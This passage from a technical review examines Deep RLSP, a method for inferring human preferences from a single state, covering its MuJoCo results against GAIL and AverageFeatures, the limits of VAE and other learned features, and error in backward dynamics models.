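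No existing method could learn a policy from a single state, so the researchers chose generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) for comparison. GAIL trains one network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and rewards the agent when the network classifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's. For each state that Deep RLSP received, GAIL received a full transition, including the action and the next state. The researchers also tested a much simpler method, AverageFeatures, which rewards states for resembling the snapshot and doesn't simulate a past.

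The table gives average scores over three training runs with different random seeds. Each cell lists the results for 1, 10 and 50 states.

| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pendulum | 1,000 | 303 / 335 / 339 | 6 / 3 / 6 | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Cheetah forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 / 6,917 / 6,078 | 6,466 / 6,245 / 4,504 | −288 / −296 / −54 |
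| Cheetah backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 / 7,917 / 7,588 | 12,443 / 12,829 / 11,616 | −335 / −283 / 2,113 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the episode | 3,274 | 68 / 47 / 72 | 99 / 159 / 65 | 991 / 813 / 501 |
| Hopper, a fall costs points | 3,363 | 1,850 / 2,998 / 1,667 | 2,537 / 3,103 / 2,078 | 990 / 784 / 508 |

The cheetah's reward at each of 1,000 steps is its speed in metres per second, minus at most 0.6 for effort, so a total score of 13,236 means that it ran at a little over 13 metres per second. From ten states, Deep RLSP learned to run forwards at about 7 metres per second without being told that running was the goal. That is roughly half the speed of the policy that produced those states. With a single state, the average score was 4,591, with a standard error of 2,073, so the result varied a lot between runs. Fifty states were no better than ten.

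Deep RLSP's average scores on the pendulum are misleading because, at every number of states, they combine one run that learned to balance the pole with two that failed completely. The Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum* gives a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stays within 0.2 radians of vertical, for up to 1,000 steps. Deep RLSP scored 303 from one state, with a standard error of 299. Since no score can be negative, three runs can produce those two figures only if one scored about 900 and the others about 4. The same calculation for 10 and 50 states gives one run close to 1,000 and two below 10.

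The hopper's score depends on how the test treats a fall. In the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the robot earns a fixed reward for each step it stays healthy, plus a reward for forward speed, and by default the episode ends when it falls. Deep RLSP's hopper did jump forwards, but it tended to topple over, and its score of 68 suggests that it usually fell within about half a second. GAIL's hopper stood still or fell over slowly, and a hopper that stands still for the whole episode earns about 1,000 points. When the researchers rescored the same policies, penalizing falls instead of ending the episode, Deep RLSP scored higher than GAIL.

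The second test is a fairer measure of whether Deep RLSP inferred that the robot should hop, but the first better measures whether anyone could use the result, since a real hopper can't continue after it falls over. Beating GAIL is also only weak evidence for Deep RLSP, because GAIL normally imitates whole demonstrations and here received only isolated transitions.

### The method that ignored the past

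AverageFeatures is a more serious rival. The idea behind it is that if a good policy led to s0, then s0 is probably a good state, and the agent should try to reach states like it. The method sets the weights directly from the snapshot:

θ = φ(s0) / ‖φ(s0)‖

The denominator is the length of the feature vector, so it scales the reward without changing which features count. Given several snapshots, AverageFeatures averages their features. It needs the same VAE as Deep RLSP but neither backward model, and it does not infer how the state came about. Dynamics matter only afterwards, when SAC is used to find a policy that earns the reward.

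On the backward cheetah, AverageFeatures reached 87–96% of the true-reward policy's score, while Deep RLSP reached 43–59%. With 10 or 50 states, the gap is many times larger than the standard errors. On the forward cheetah, the averages are too close to tell apart, although Deep RLSP's scores varied much less with 10 states (a standard error of 421, against 2,352). AverageFeatures also had the higher average on the hopper in five of the six comparisons. Most of the successes in the table are therefore poor evidence that simulating the past helps, because AverageFeatures did about as well or better without it.

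The contents of a MuJoCo state largely explain this. The cheetah's state consists of 17 numbers, nine of which are velocities, and the true reward depends mostly on one of them, forward velocity. A single state from a cheetah running backwards at 13 metres per second therefore already includes the velocity that matters, and a reward for resembling that state is close to a reward for running backwards. Working out how the cheetah reached that speed adds nothing, and errors in the simulated past can only make the inference worse. Lindner and Shah acknowledge that velocities make the task a little easier than it sounds, but for running they may make it much easier. A photograph of the cheetah would not show its speed and might not show which way it was running.

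How a program uses the snapshots still matters. The Waypoints variant rewarded the agent for coming close to any one of them instead of averaging their features. Its cheetahs scored between −10 and −509, so they made almost no forward progress.

AverageFeatures does much worse when the snapshot doesn't display the goal so directly. It failed in several of the gridworlds, and some of the failures are easy to predict from the formula. When the vase is intact, the number of broken vases is 0, so AverageFeatures gives broken vases a weight of 0 and doesn't penalize breaking one. The snapshot alone doesn't show that Alice took trouble to keep that number at 0. To infer this, the program has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which requires knowing the dynamics. Alice's battery room has the opposite problem. One spare battery is left, so AverageFeatures gives spare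 batteries a positive weight, even though Alice wants to use them.

The pendulum is the only MuJoCo task in the table where Deep RLSP clearly achieved something that AverageFeatures couldn't. AverageFeatures kept the pole up for only three to six steps, probably because a balanced pole's angle and velocities are close to zero. A running cheetah can earn more by going further in the direction of the snapshot, but a balanced pole has no such direction, so the snapshot's features are a bad guide to what to reward. Comparing the snapshot with trajectories in which the pole falls is more useful, because it shows which features change during a fall. Deep RLSP succeeded in only one of three runs at each number of states, so the results are weak support for this explanation.

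### Two skills without a reward

Deep RLSP is more useful for behaviour that people would struggle to describe as a reward than for running and hopping, which have simple reward functions and can be taught without it. To find such behaviour, Lindner and Shah ran DADS, an algorithm that discovers distinct behaviours without a reward, on the half-cheetah. They discarded every form of running and were left with two skills. In one, the cheetah balances on its front leg and slowly moves forwards, and in the other it makes big leaps.

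These skills had no true reward to score them by, so the researchers judged them by watching videos. They also tried to measure how similar each imitation was to the original by how quickly a network could learn to tell them apart, but the results were inconclusive.

Deep RLSP learned the balancing skill fairly well from one state. Its cheetah stood on its front leg and hopped slowly forwards, though more erratically than the original, and it sometimes dropped back onto its feet or fell on its back. Policies learned from 10 and 50 states had similar trouble. The short horizon may cause the falls, because comparing trajectories over half a second does little to favor a posture that will last for ten seconds.

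Leaping was harder to learn. From one state the cheetah hopped erratically, from ten its jumps were slightly bigger, and from fifty it matched the original fairly closely. This is probably because a single state gives less information about leaping than about balancing. A cheetah on one leg with slow-moving joints is unlikely to be halfway through a flip, so it is probably balancing on purpose, but one in mid-air at high speed could be doing many things, and half a second of simulated past isn't enough to tell which.

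Neither AverageFeatures nor Waypoints produced anything like either skill. This is the best evidence from MuJoCo that simulating the past helps with more complicated behaviour, and it fits the results from the gridworlds. Many states share some features with a cheetah balancing on one leg, but few sequences of actions lead to that position, and only a method that considers those sequences can use that fact. The comparison with GAIL was less clear. With one transition, GAIL's cheetah balanced on its front leg and head but barely moved forwards, and with more transitions it stopped balancing. GAIL's leap with 50 transitions was slightly smoother than Deep RLSP's.

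This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only two skills on one robot and the people who judged the videos had designed the method. The skill tests also differed from the earlier ones in a way that favoured Deep RLSP. For running and hopping, the researchers used SAC to optimize the inferred reward heavily before scoring the result. For the skills, they judged the policy that Deep RLSP had trained while inferring the reward, which was optimized only a little after each change to θ. When they optimized the learned skill rewards heavily, the behaviour got worse.

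Optimizing a correct reward function more thoroughly should produce better behaviour. The decline means that the inferred rewards were at least partly wrong, and that the weakly trained policy had not yet reached the states where they were wrong. This is unsurprising because Deep RLSP only compares the simulated pasts with what its current policy does over the next ten steps. The reward can therefore be badly wrong in states that neither set of trajectories visits, and a powerful optimizer will eventually reach those states.

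These experiments could keep the policy and ignore the reward because Alice and the robot had the same body. Lindner and Shah point out that their bodies will differ in a realistic application. A robot on wheels can't copy the way Alice steps around a vase, so it would have to find its own way to satisfy the inferred reward. For the two skills, however, the reward Deep RLSP learned was less reliable than the policy.

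## Why do the features decide which preferences can be found, and what does a variational autoencoder miss?

Deep RLSP's reward is a weighted sum of features that a VAE learns before the program uses the snapshot. Lindner and Shah decided against having a neural network learn the whole reward function from the gradient, features included, because a single state contains too little information to show which features matter. The network might learn to recognize the snapshot and reward nothing else.

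The features therefore have to come from somewhere else, such as a programmer, a large set of unlabelled observations or people's judgements. That choice, made before the inference starts, determines which preferences it can find.

### What a weighted sum can express

The *span* of the features is the set of rewards that θ·φ(s) can produce across all possible weights θ. Suppose φ returns the same numbers for a room whether its vase is whole or broken. Both states then have the same reward whatever the weights are, so the robot can't represent a preference for keeping the vase whole. Neither more snapshots nor a perfect dynamics model would help.

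Even when the features contain the right information, a weighted sum may not be able to use it. If the only feature is the temperature t, the reward θt can favour hotter rooms or colder ones, but it can't favour a room at 20 degrees over both. With t² as a second feature, the weights 40 and −1 give a reward of 40t − t², which is highest at exactly 20. The balanced pole poses the same problem, since its angle of zero is in the middle of the range.

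Adding features lets the robot represent more rewards, but too many features can be a problem. With a separate feature for every state, the robot could represent any reward, including a useless one for being in s0. A count of broken vases works better because many states share it, so what the robot learns from one vase applies to others.

Deep RLSP needed hand-written features for the doors in the vase gridworld because nothing in *self-supervised* learning, which trains a model to predict one part of unlabelled data from another, would single out a location. A program could give every square its own feature. The doors would then be in the span, but the robot could also come to value the square where Alice happened to be standing. Something similar happened in the orchard, where AverageFeatures rewarded the robot for staying at its original location, so it avoided the furthest tree.

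### The same information in a different encoding

AverageFeatures gave no weight to broken vases because their count in s0 was zero. Lindner and Shah call this a quirk of the encoding. If the feature counted unbroken vases, its value in s0 would be 1, the weight would be positive, and AverageFeatures would probably protect the vase. In a room with one vase, the two counts contain the same information, since each is 1 minus the other.

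With RLSP and Deep RLSP, the robot avoids the vase whether the feature counts broken or unbroken vases, because the gradient is −p for broken vases and +p for unbroken ones.

The scale of a feature affects what RLSP and Deep RLSP learn. Suppose an encoder represents a broken vase as 0.1 instead of 1. The gradient for that weight is then a tenth as large, and each unit of weight has a tenth of the effect on the reward, so the learned reward for a broken vase changes a hundred times more slowly. Deep RLSP has few updates in which to make up for this, at most ten at each horizon from one step to ten, or about a hundred in all. RLSP's prior also makes it harder to learn a strong preference from a small feature, because the weight has to be ten times as large to give the same reward, and a Gaussian prior penalizes the square of the weight.

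A useful feature function must therefore represent the vase, in a form that a weighted sum can use, and strongly enough for the weight to be learned. VAE training does not optimize for any of these properties.

### When a VAE drops a detail

The loss that a VAE minimizes has two terms:

loss = E[−ln p(x | z)] + c × KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the input, such as an image, and z is the list of latent numbers. The encoder turns x into a bell-shaped distribution q over values of z, and the decoder predicts x from a sample of z. The first term is the reconstruction error. If the decoder's noise has variance n, this term is the squared error divided by 2n, plus a constant. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far q is from p(z), a standard bell curve that is the same for every input. An encoder that gives the same q for every input can make this term zero, so the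 term in effect penalizes information about x in z, and the KL weight c sets how strongly.

Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, solved exactly the case where the encoder and decoder are linear. The variation in a set of images can be split into uncorrelated directions, each a pattern of pixels that change together. The VAE keeps a direction only if its variance v is greater than c × n.

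A short calculation shows why. If the encoder passes on R units of information about a direction, the squared error falls from v to v·e^(−2R), so the direction adds

v·e^(−2R) / 2n + c·R

to the loss. Near R = 0, each extra unit of information lowers the first term by v/n and raises the second by c. If v/n is less than c, even a tiny amount of information costs more than it saves, and the loss is lowest when the encoder passes on none.

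For example, the vase might cover nine pixels of a camera image in which brightness runs from 0 to 1. Each of those pixels differs by 0.5 between the whole vase and the broken one, and the two states are equally common in the training data. Each pixel is then 0.25 above or below its average, so its variance is 0.0625, and the variances of the nine pixels add up to about 0.56. A shadow that changes 400 pixels by the same amount has a total variance of 25.

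With c and n both equal to 1, the threshold is 1, so the VAE keeps the shadow and drops the vase. Ignoring the shadow would add 12.5 to the loss, while encoding it adds about 2.1. Ignoring the vase adds 0.28. Encoding half a unit of information about the vase would reduce that to 0.10 but add another 0.5. The latent numbers are therefore the same whether the vase is whole or broken, and no θ can express Alice's preference. At this contrast, the vase would have to cover more than 16 pixels to be worth encoding.

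The variance also depends on how often each state appears in the data. If only 1% of the images show a broken vase, the variance of the nine pixels falls to 0.02. If the vase never breaks during data collection, the variance is zero and no setting of c will preserve the difference. Lindner and Shah suggest that the initial data could come from random movement, people playing in the environment or an agent that seeks novelty. They note that this choice determines the quality of the features.

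The number of latents also limits what a VAE can encode. Wang and Ziyin show that a VAE with too few latents drops the directions with the smallest variances first. If thirty other things in the room, such as curtains, shadows and a television, each account for more variance than the vase, a VAE with thirty latents won't encode the vase, even at a very low KL weight.

Real encoders are nonlinear, so the formula is only a guide to what they do, though a fairly good one. Wang and Ziyin trained nonlinear VAEs with five latents on images of handwritten digits, and the thresholds from their theory roughly predicted the KL weights at which successive kinds of variation disappeared. The generated digits became blurrier with each loss, until the network produced the same image every time. Their theory describes the best solution but doesn't show whether training finds it. *Learning Dynamics in Linear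 VAE* (2023) derives a similar threshold from the training process.

Wang and Ziyin point out that discarding small variations is often useful, because many of them are noise. But nothing in the loss distinguishes a small vase from noise, which is a problem for inferring preferences.

A VAE can also misrepresent which states are close together. If Alice switches off the light, nearly every pixel changes, so the two states may be far apart in the latent space even though a single action separates them. In *Stable Reinforcement Learning with Autoencoders for Tactile and Visual Data*, van Hoof, Chen and colleagues addressed this mismatch by adding a layer that predicts the next latent state, so that the network has to reconstruct the next observation instead of the current one.

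### An easy test for the features

Deep RLSP's VAE avoided most of these problems because it had almost nothing to discard. It used 30 latent numbers to encode a list of joint positions and velocities, which has only 17 entries for the cheetah. Lindner and Shah also set the KL weight to 0.001. In the linear example, this divides the threshold by 1,000, so the VAE would easily keep the nine-pixel vase.

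Lindner and Shah chose the low weight because it made the reconstructions much better. They suspected that the standard weight of 1 was too high for a latent space larger than the input. In the linear theory, however, the threshold doesn't depend on the number of latents, which suggests another explanation. Some joint angles and speeds may have varied too little to pass a threshold of 1.

Either way, the MuJoCo results are weak evidence about whether a VAE can find the features that matter in a large input. They show that a VAE can rewrite a short list of relevant numbers as a slightly longer list without losing the cheetah's speed. With camera images, a VAE would have to drop most of the variation. A very low KL weight and many latents would preserve more of it, but we would then have to infer many reward weights from one snapshot, most of them for things nobody cares about.

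The features also have to be good from the start. Deep RLSP trained its VAE on 100 rollouts of random movement and then kept it fixed. Lindner and Shah also tried training the VAE and the backward dynamics model further on states the program visited later, but this didn't help and sometimes made the results much worse. They think the features changed so much that the networks that depended on them lost what they had learned.

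### Small objects and busy backgrounds

Most of the recent evidence about features comes from agents that already have a reward, so it measures task performance rather than how well preferences can be inferred. But it does test whether an object's size affects what a network learns about it. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) modifies DreamerV3, a widely used world model that learns its features by reconstructing images. It removes the decoder and instead trains the latent state to match the encoder's output for the image, with a penalty for redundant features. The two versions did about equally well on standard control tasks, but the one without a decoder did substantially better on a new set of tasks in which the important objects are tiny, such as a target a third of its usual size.

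*StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) looks more directly at what the features contain. In its test environment, a geometric shape appears in front of video clips. The agent's actions change its colour, shape and size, but its position is random at every step, so knowing the position doesn't help predict anything. DreamerV3 still recorded the position almost perfectly. Position matters a lot for reconstructing the image, because drawing the object in the wrong place gets many pixels wrong. When DreamerV3 predicted fifteen steps ahead without seeing more images, it lost track of the shape.

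The advantage of reconstruction depends on what else is in the image. *TaskSense* (2026) notes that reconstruction suits standard benchmarks, where the background stays still and the relevant objects fill much of the scene, but degrades when the scene is cluttered or those objects are small. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in small experiments: a method without reconstruction matched one with it when there were no distractions, and clearly beat it when there were simple distractors or natural videos in the background. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that reconstruction is better when the irrelevant parts of the input vary little, and that predicting in the latent space is better when they vary a lot, as they usually do in real data.

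However, removing the decoder doesn't guarantee that small details survive. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) tests this by training new decoders to reconstruct images of a robot arm handling household objects from frozen features. LeWorldModel learns without reconstruction, and even a large decoder trained on its features recovered the general layout but blurred parts of the robot and the objects. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), a robot's policy improved more when its world model was trained with a reconstruction loss than without one, probably because the features included more detail about the objects.

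These results are consistent if reconstruction preserves whatever covers many pixels and the alternatives preserve whatever their objectives require. Features learned either way could omit a vase.

### What the other objectives keep

Each way of training an encoder defines a different job for the features, and the encoder can drop anything the job doesn't require.

| Objective | What the features must make possible | What the encoder may drop |
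|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, as in a VAE | Redrawing the input | Small or rare details |
| Forward information | Telling which state will follow from a state and an action | Unpredictable noise |
| Contrastive learning over time | Telling the next frame from frames chosen at random | Things that change quickly, or that are the same in every recording |
| Inverse dynamics | Naming the action taken between two states | Anything that doesn't help to identify the action |
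| Bisimulation | Grouping states with the same rewards and the same futures | Anything irrelevant to the given reward |
| Self-prediction | Predicting the next latent state | Differences between outcomes, if merging them makes prediction easier |
| Frozen pretrained features | The task on which the network was first trained | Details irrelevant to that task |

When inferring preferences, we don't know the reward in advance, so we want features that work for any reward. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, asked which objectives guarantee this. They call features sufficient if two states have the same features only when every action has the same optimal value in both. They proved that maximizing forward information, which is how much knowing the current features and action reduces uncertainty about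 the next features, is sufficient for every reward function. Learning inverse dynamics is not sufficient, and neither is predicting future features from current ones without the action.

They then tested the theory in a video game where the player moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. They trained each encoder on 50,000 random transitions, then trained an agent to play using the frozen features. Because the player doesn't control the fruit, the inverse-dynamics features recorded the fruit's position poorly, and the agent learned more slowly and scored lower. In another version, the paddle was a gripper that had to be open to catch anything. The features that ignored actions were no better than chance at showing whether the gripper was open, because the player could open or close it at any moment, so its current state was useless for prediction. Coloured circles in the background made both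 failures worse. The features based on forward information worked in every version.

This is encouraging for preference inference, but a sufficient representation has two drawbacks. It distinguishes the states that need to be distinguished, but it may do so in a way that only a neural network can decode, and RLSP needs a weighted sum of features. The representation also has to retain everything predictable, whether or not anyone cares about it. Rakelly and colleagues suspect that no smaller representation would work for every policy. If they are right, an encoder needs some information about what matters in a room to compress it much further.

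Inverse-dynamics features could omit the vase even though a robot can break it. To tell that the robot stepped left, the features only need to include its position before and after the step. Whether the vase broke doesn't help identify that action, so the encoder can drop it. It also matters whose actions the features describe. The evidence in s0 concerns what Alice could change, and a robot on wheels that records its own movements will learn little about watering plants or arranging shoes.

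*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues, 2024) addresses a related weakness, which is that one-step inverse dynamics registers a wall only when the agent is about to hit it. Its method gives two states similar features only if they are alike in this one-step sense and the same actions lead from both to states with similar features, so a wall affects the features from further away. The encoder learned from random movements without reward, and it helped agents learn more quickly to navigate mazes and realistic scans of buildings. But it is designed to ignore whatever the agent can't control, which might include things that Alice values.

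Their method adapts *bisimulation*, which treats two states as equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each group of equivalent states. Using the original version here would be circular, because it needs the reward we are trying to infer. We couldn't use the robot's specified reward instead either. If that reward is only for reaching the purple door, and a broken vase doesn't block the way, a room with a broken vase is equivalent to the same room with an intact one.

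Contrastive features depend on how things vary in the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that the version they used tended to capture whatever stays the same within a recording but differs between recordings. One example was an object that the agent couldn't affect, which stood still throughout each recording but changed position between them. When the background was random images, a simple readout from the features explained 80% of the variation in the object's position. This fell to 13% when the background was a continuous video, because the video was also consistent within a recording and the features mostly captured it instead. By the same logic, the features are likely to represent a vase if it stands in different places in different homes, but not if the robot has only ever seen one room.

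Self-predictive methods train the encoder and predictor together, so that the predicted latent state matches the encoder's output for the next observation. An encoder that returned the same numbers for every image would make every prediction correct, so researchers add terms to the loss to prevent this collapse. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a partial collapse can still occur. If a robot can step left or right and the encoder gives both outcomes the same latent state, the prediction is exactly right for both actions, but the latent state no longer shows which way the robot moved. Adding an inverse dynamics loss, which measures how well the action can be predicted from the latent states before and after it, penalizes this. If the actions are −1 and +1 and equally common, the best guess from the merged state is 0, which has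 a squared error of 1 every time.

Shi and colleagues tested the addition on a task in which a robot pushes a block into position. It raised the success rate from 72% to 88% when the scenes always looked the same, and from 9% to 77% when they came in 24 visual styles. Vases are a harder case because the encoder could represent whole and broken vases the same way while still recording where the robot went, and inverse dynamics would not penalize that.

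Self-prediction also leaves the encoding partly to chance. According to *Social-JEPA* (2026), any reversible linear mixing of the latent numbers gives nearly the same loss. Different weights can undo the mixing, so the span stays the same and the robot can express the same preferences. But the mixing can change each feature's scale and where its zero lies relative to the others, which can affect what AverageFeatures rewards and how quickly Deep RLSP learns.

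Frozen pretrained features avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on the robot's own data. *WoMAP* (2025), which studies robots that search for objects described in words, compared encoders trained from scratch with DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a very large collection of images. The frozen DINOv2 features were a more reliable basis for predicting dynamics and rewards, while adding a reconstruction loss generally made the world model worse. In Alice's room, such a network may well distinguish a whole vase from a broken one even if the robot has never seen a vase break. It is less clear whether a weighted sum of its features could express the distinction, and with a long feature vector, a great many weights would again have to be inferred from one snapshot.

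### Learning the features from people

None of these objectives includes information about what people care about. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can't determine from observations alone whether something predictable but uncontrollable matters. When they also trained their features to predict the task's reward, an agent's score at catching a ball in a cup rose from about 100 to about 300, because the features now included the ball. Preference inference has no reward to predict, but people could supply similar information by comparing outcomes.

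An early example is Bayesian REX, which Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, used to learn Atari games without seeing the score. Like Deep RLSP, it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of learned features, 64 in this case. The encoder learned from several tasks at once. Inverse dynamics directed it to the player's movements, forward dynamics to short-term changes in the game, and predicting the time between two frames to long-term progress, while a VAE loss encouraged it to keep some of everything else. It also had to predict which of two demonstrations was better:

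P(j is better than i) = exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

Here R is the total reward of a demonstration, so this is the Boltzmann-rational rule for two options (with β set to 1).

Brown and colleagues worried that features learned from comparisons alone would overfit to the few available labels. Combining the comparisons with the self-supervised tasks worked better than using either alone. With 12 mediocre demonstrations and the 66 comparisons between them, the resulting agents beat the best demonstration in all five games. In Breakout, they averaged about 390, while the best demonstration scored 32. But the comparisons came from the true game scores, so they had none of the mistakes people would make.

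The inferred rewards could still be badly wrong outside the demonstrations. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had a higher predicted reward than any of the trained policies it was compared with, although its true score was zero. Better demonstrations had tended to last longer, so the inferred reward probably included a small bonus for each time step, and doing nothing made the game last a very long time. The method's uncertainty estimate did rate this policy as very risky. Ranking just two more games, one of them played by the do-nothing policy, corrected a similar problem in Breakout.

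Comparisons can solve the pixel problem directly. If somebody compares two images of a room that differ only in whether the vase is broken, the network can't predict the answer unless its features distinguish the two. This is true whether the vase covers nine pixels or 400, as long as the encoder can detect it. A comparison also gives information about differences that are rare in the robot's own data.

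The drawback is that someone has to answer the questions, and inferring preferences from a state was meant to avoid that. Sixty-six comparisons are not many, but a home contains many more relevant distinctions than an Atari game. This would be less of a problem if people had to answer only once for many homes. Most people can tell a whole vase from a broken one even if they disagree about how much the difference matters, so shared labels could supply the features while the snapshot of each home supplied the weights.

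That division of work would not cover every preference. One of two identical mugs may have belonged to Alice's grandmother, and no training on other people's kitchens would produce a feature for that. Like the doors in the gridworld, the mug has no visible property that distinguishes it, so Alice would have to tell the robot about it.

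## Why do dynamics models trained by supervised learning fail, and can they be repaired?

Even if the features include the vase, the robot has to reconstruct what Alice did before the snapshot. Deep RLSP does this with a backward dynamics model, a five-layer network that Lindner and Shah trained on recorded transitions. They found it hard to make these models good enough, and thought this could seriously limit the method's practical use.

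### One present, many pasts

Physics usually determines what follows from a state and an action much more tightly than what came before. Suppose Alice has just put a cup on the table, and it could have come from the left shelf or the right shelf. Both pasts lead to the same present, so by Bayes' rule the probability of each depends only on how often cups come from that shelf. If 90% of the cups in the training data came from the left shelf, a backward model that has learned the data perfectly will give that shelf a probability of 90%. If Alice keeps all her cups on the right, the model will be wrong about her, even though every transition in its data was real. A forward model trained on the same data would not have this problem, because a cup placed on the table ends up there whichever shelf it came from.

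Lindner and Shah give the example of Alice walking out of San Francisco airport. A backward policy should infer one flight if she started in New York and another if she started in Tokyo, but it can only do so if all its training trajectories begin where hers did. Deep RLSP gives up the information about where she started, and its backward dynamics model learns mostly from random movement, before the algorithm has any estimate of Alice's preferences. Lindner and Shah tried to restore some of the missing information by giving more weight to simulated pasts whose earliest state resembled a known starting state, but this made little difference in their tests.

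Training on squared error also leads a network to predict the average of the possible earlier states, even when that average is impossible. Suppose the two shelves are one metre to the left and one metre to the right of the table, and cups come from each equally often. A network that always predicts the left shelf has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. A network that predicts the midpoint has an error of 1 every time. Training therefore favours the midpoint, where the cup would be hanging in the air between the shelves. The next backward step then starts from this impossible state, which is unlike anything in the training data. Averaging would be just as harmful in a backward policy, because if Alice could have walked around the vase on either side, the average of the two routes would go through it.

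A *mixture density network* can avoid this by predicting several bell curves with a probability for each, so it can centre one on each shelf. Deep RLSP uses a mixture of five for its backward policy. When Lindner and Shah tried the same kind of network for the backward dynamics, the results did not improve. They suspect this is because MuJoCo is almost deterministic in both directions, so the cheetah's state and last action nearly always determine its previous state. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about rooms with two shelves. Many current world models also allow for several outcomes because, as Oh explains, they sample latent states at random. A backward model could do the same, but its probabilities would still reflect the behaviour in its training data.

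Some recent world models learn to predict backwards, though for purposes other than inferring preferences. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) adds a reverse world model to DreamerV3 to help explain an agent's behaviour. Training it requires little more than reversing the order of the recorded data and having the network learn to predict the previous latent state.

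*Σ-LeWM* (Zu, Przystupa and colleagues, 2026) uses backward prediction only to improve the latent states of a forward model. During training, the network is given a latent state and the action that led to it, and must identify the true earlier state in a batch of 128. Together with a similar task for inverse dynamics, this raised the planner's success rate from 71% to 83% on one simulated manipulation task and from 54% to 81% on another. But identifying the true earlier state among 128 candidates is much easier than generating it, and the planner only simulates forwards. A backward component of this kind could at most rank earlier states that another model had proposed.

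### How errors grow in each direction

To simulate ten steps into the past, the program has to use the backward model ten times, each time starting from the model's own last prediction. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct state, and let L be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the difference between two states. (L is called the *Lipschitz constant*.) The error after each step is then at most L times the previous error, plus a new error of up to ε. Adding these up over T steps gives

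error after T steps ≤ ε + Lε + L²ε + … + L^(T−1)ε = ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derived a bound of this kind for models that predict probabilities. With a one-step error of 0.01, the limit depends enormously on L:

| L | Limit after 10 steps | Limit after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 11.8 |
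| 1.25 | 0.33 | 32.3 |

At L = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but the sum is εT. Real errors can be much smaller than these limits, since they may partly cancel. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that long rollouts can amplify small errors very quickly unless the dynamics shrink differences.

Friction shrinks errors when the model predicts forwards in time and enlarges them when it predicts backwards. Suppose a cup sliding across a tabletop keeps 80% of its speed at each step. If the model's estimate of the speed is off by 1 metre per second, the error is only 0.8 after the next step, so L is 0.8 and old errors fade. To run the same motion backwards, the model has to divide the speed by 0.8, which multiplies the error by 1.25. The first and last rows of the table therefore describe the same cup in the two directions. After thirty steps, the limit on the error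 is more than 600 times as large for the past as for the future.

Once the cup has stopped, its earlier speed is lost completely. It might have slid there from anywhere, or it might not have moved all day. Most things in a home are at rest when a robot arrives, so this is the normal case. Deep RLSP's tests were easier in this respect because the snapshots included velocities.

Even so, Lindner and Shah got worse results with a horizon of 30 steps than with 10. For the cheetah, 30 steps is a second and a half. The simulated pasts looked reasonable to them for up to 10 steps, but the errors became much larger between 10 and 30. We would expect this from compounding error, although a visual check can't establish how fast the errors grew. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) describes a more exact test, which runs a model on its own predictions and records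 the squared error at each step, scaled so that errors in different environments are comparable.

Lindner and Shah had already taken several precautions. Their network predicts the change from a state to the one before it, which worked better than predicting the earlier state directly. They added a little noise to the training data to make the network more robust, and clipped its outputs to the range of values seen in training. Clipping stops errors from growing without limit, but it also rules out predictions more extreme than the training data.

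In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained forward and backward models with the same architecture on 24 recorded datasets and measured their squared error over a single step. The errors were similar on many datasets, such as the one for a hopper moving at random, where the error was 0.0010 forwards and 0.0012 backwards. For a half-cheetah moving at random, however, the error was 0.127 forwards and 1.422 backwards, about eleven times as large. Deep RLSP trained its own backward model in a setting close to this one. Joint friction and contact with the ground may partly explain the difference, but they can't fully explain it because the hopper has both too.

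Wang and colleagues simulated only one step backwards for the half-cheetah and a walking robot, and five steps in their other environments. Deep RLSP's ten steps were ambitious by comparison.

### What random movement never shows

A model's average error also depends on which states are in the test. Deep RLSP's backward model for the cheetah learned from 1,000 random rollouts, or about a million transitions, but these rollouts contain very little information about how a cheetah runs. The pendulum was an extreme case and needed data from an expert.

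The problem gets much worse in a kitchen. Suppose making tea takes ten actions in the right order, and the robot has five options at each step. A robot acting at random would succeed about once in ten million attempts, so its data would almost certainly contain no examples of tea being made. As with the house of cards, the states that provide the best evidence of what somebody wants are the least likely to appear in random data.

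In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can gather new data as its policy improves and retrain the model on it. When Lindner and Shah retrained the features and the backward dynamics model together, the other networks lost what they had learned (*catastrophic forgetting*). But the backward dynamics model works on the raw state, so retraining it alone with the features fixed might have worked better.

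Even then, the robot would only gather data on things it can do itself, so it might never learn from that data how a cake is made. Recordings of people going about their day would cover more of the relevant states and would also help the backward model estimate which pasts are common.

### When a policy exploits the model

Accidental errors in a dynamics model become more dangerous when an optimizer searches for a policy that scores well in the model, because the search tends to find the places where the model is wrong in the policy's favour. This is called *model exploitation*. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a U-shaped maze. The recorded data contain only trajectories that never hit a wall, so a forward model trained on them has no information about walls. It will predict a shortcut straight through the wall to the goal, and a policy trained in the model will take it.

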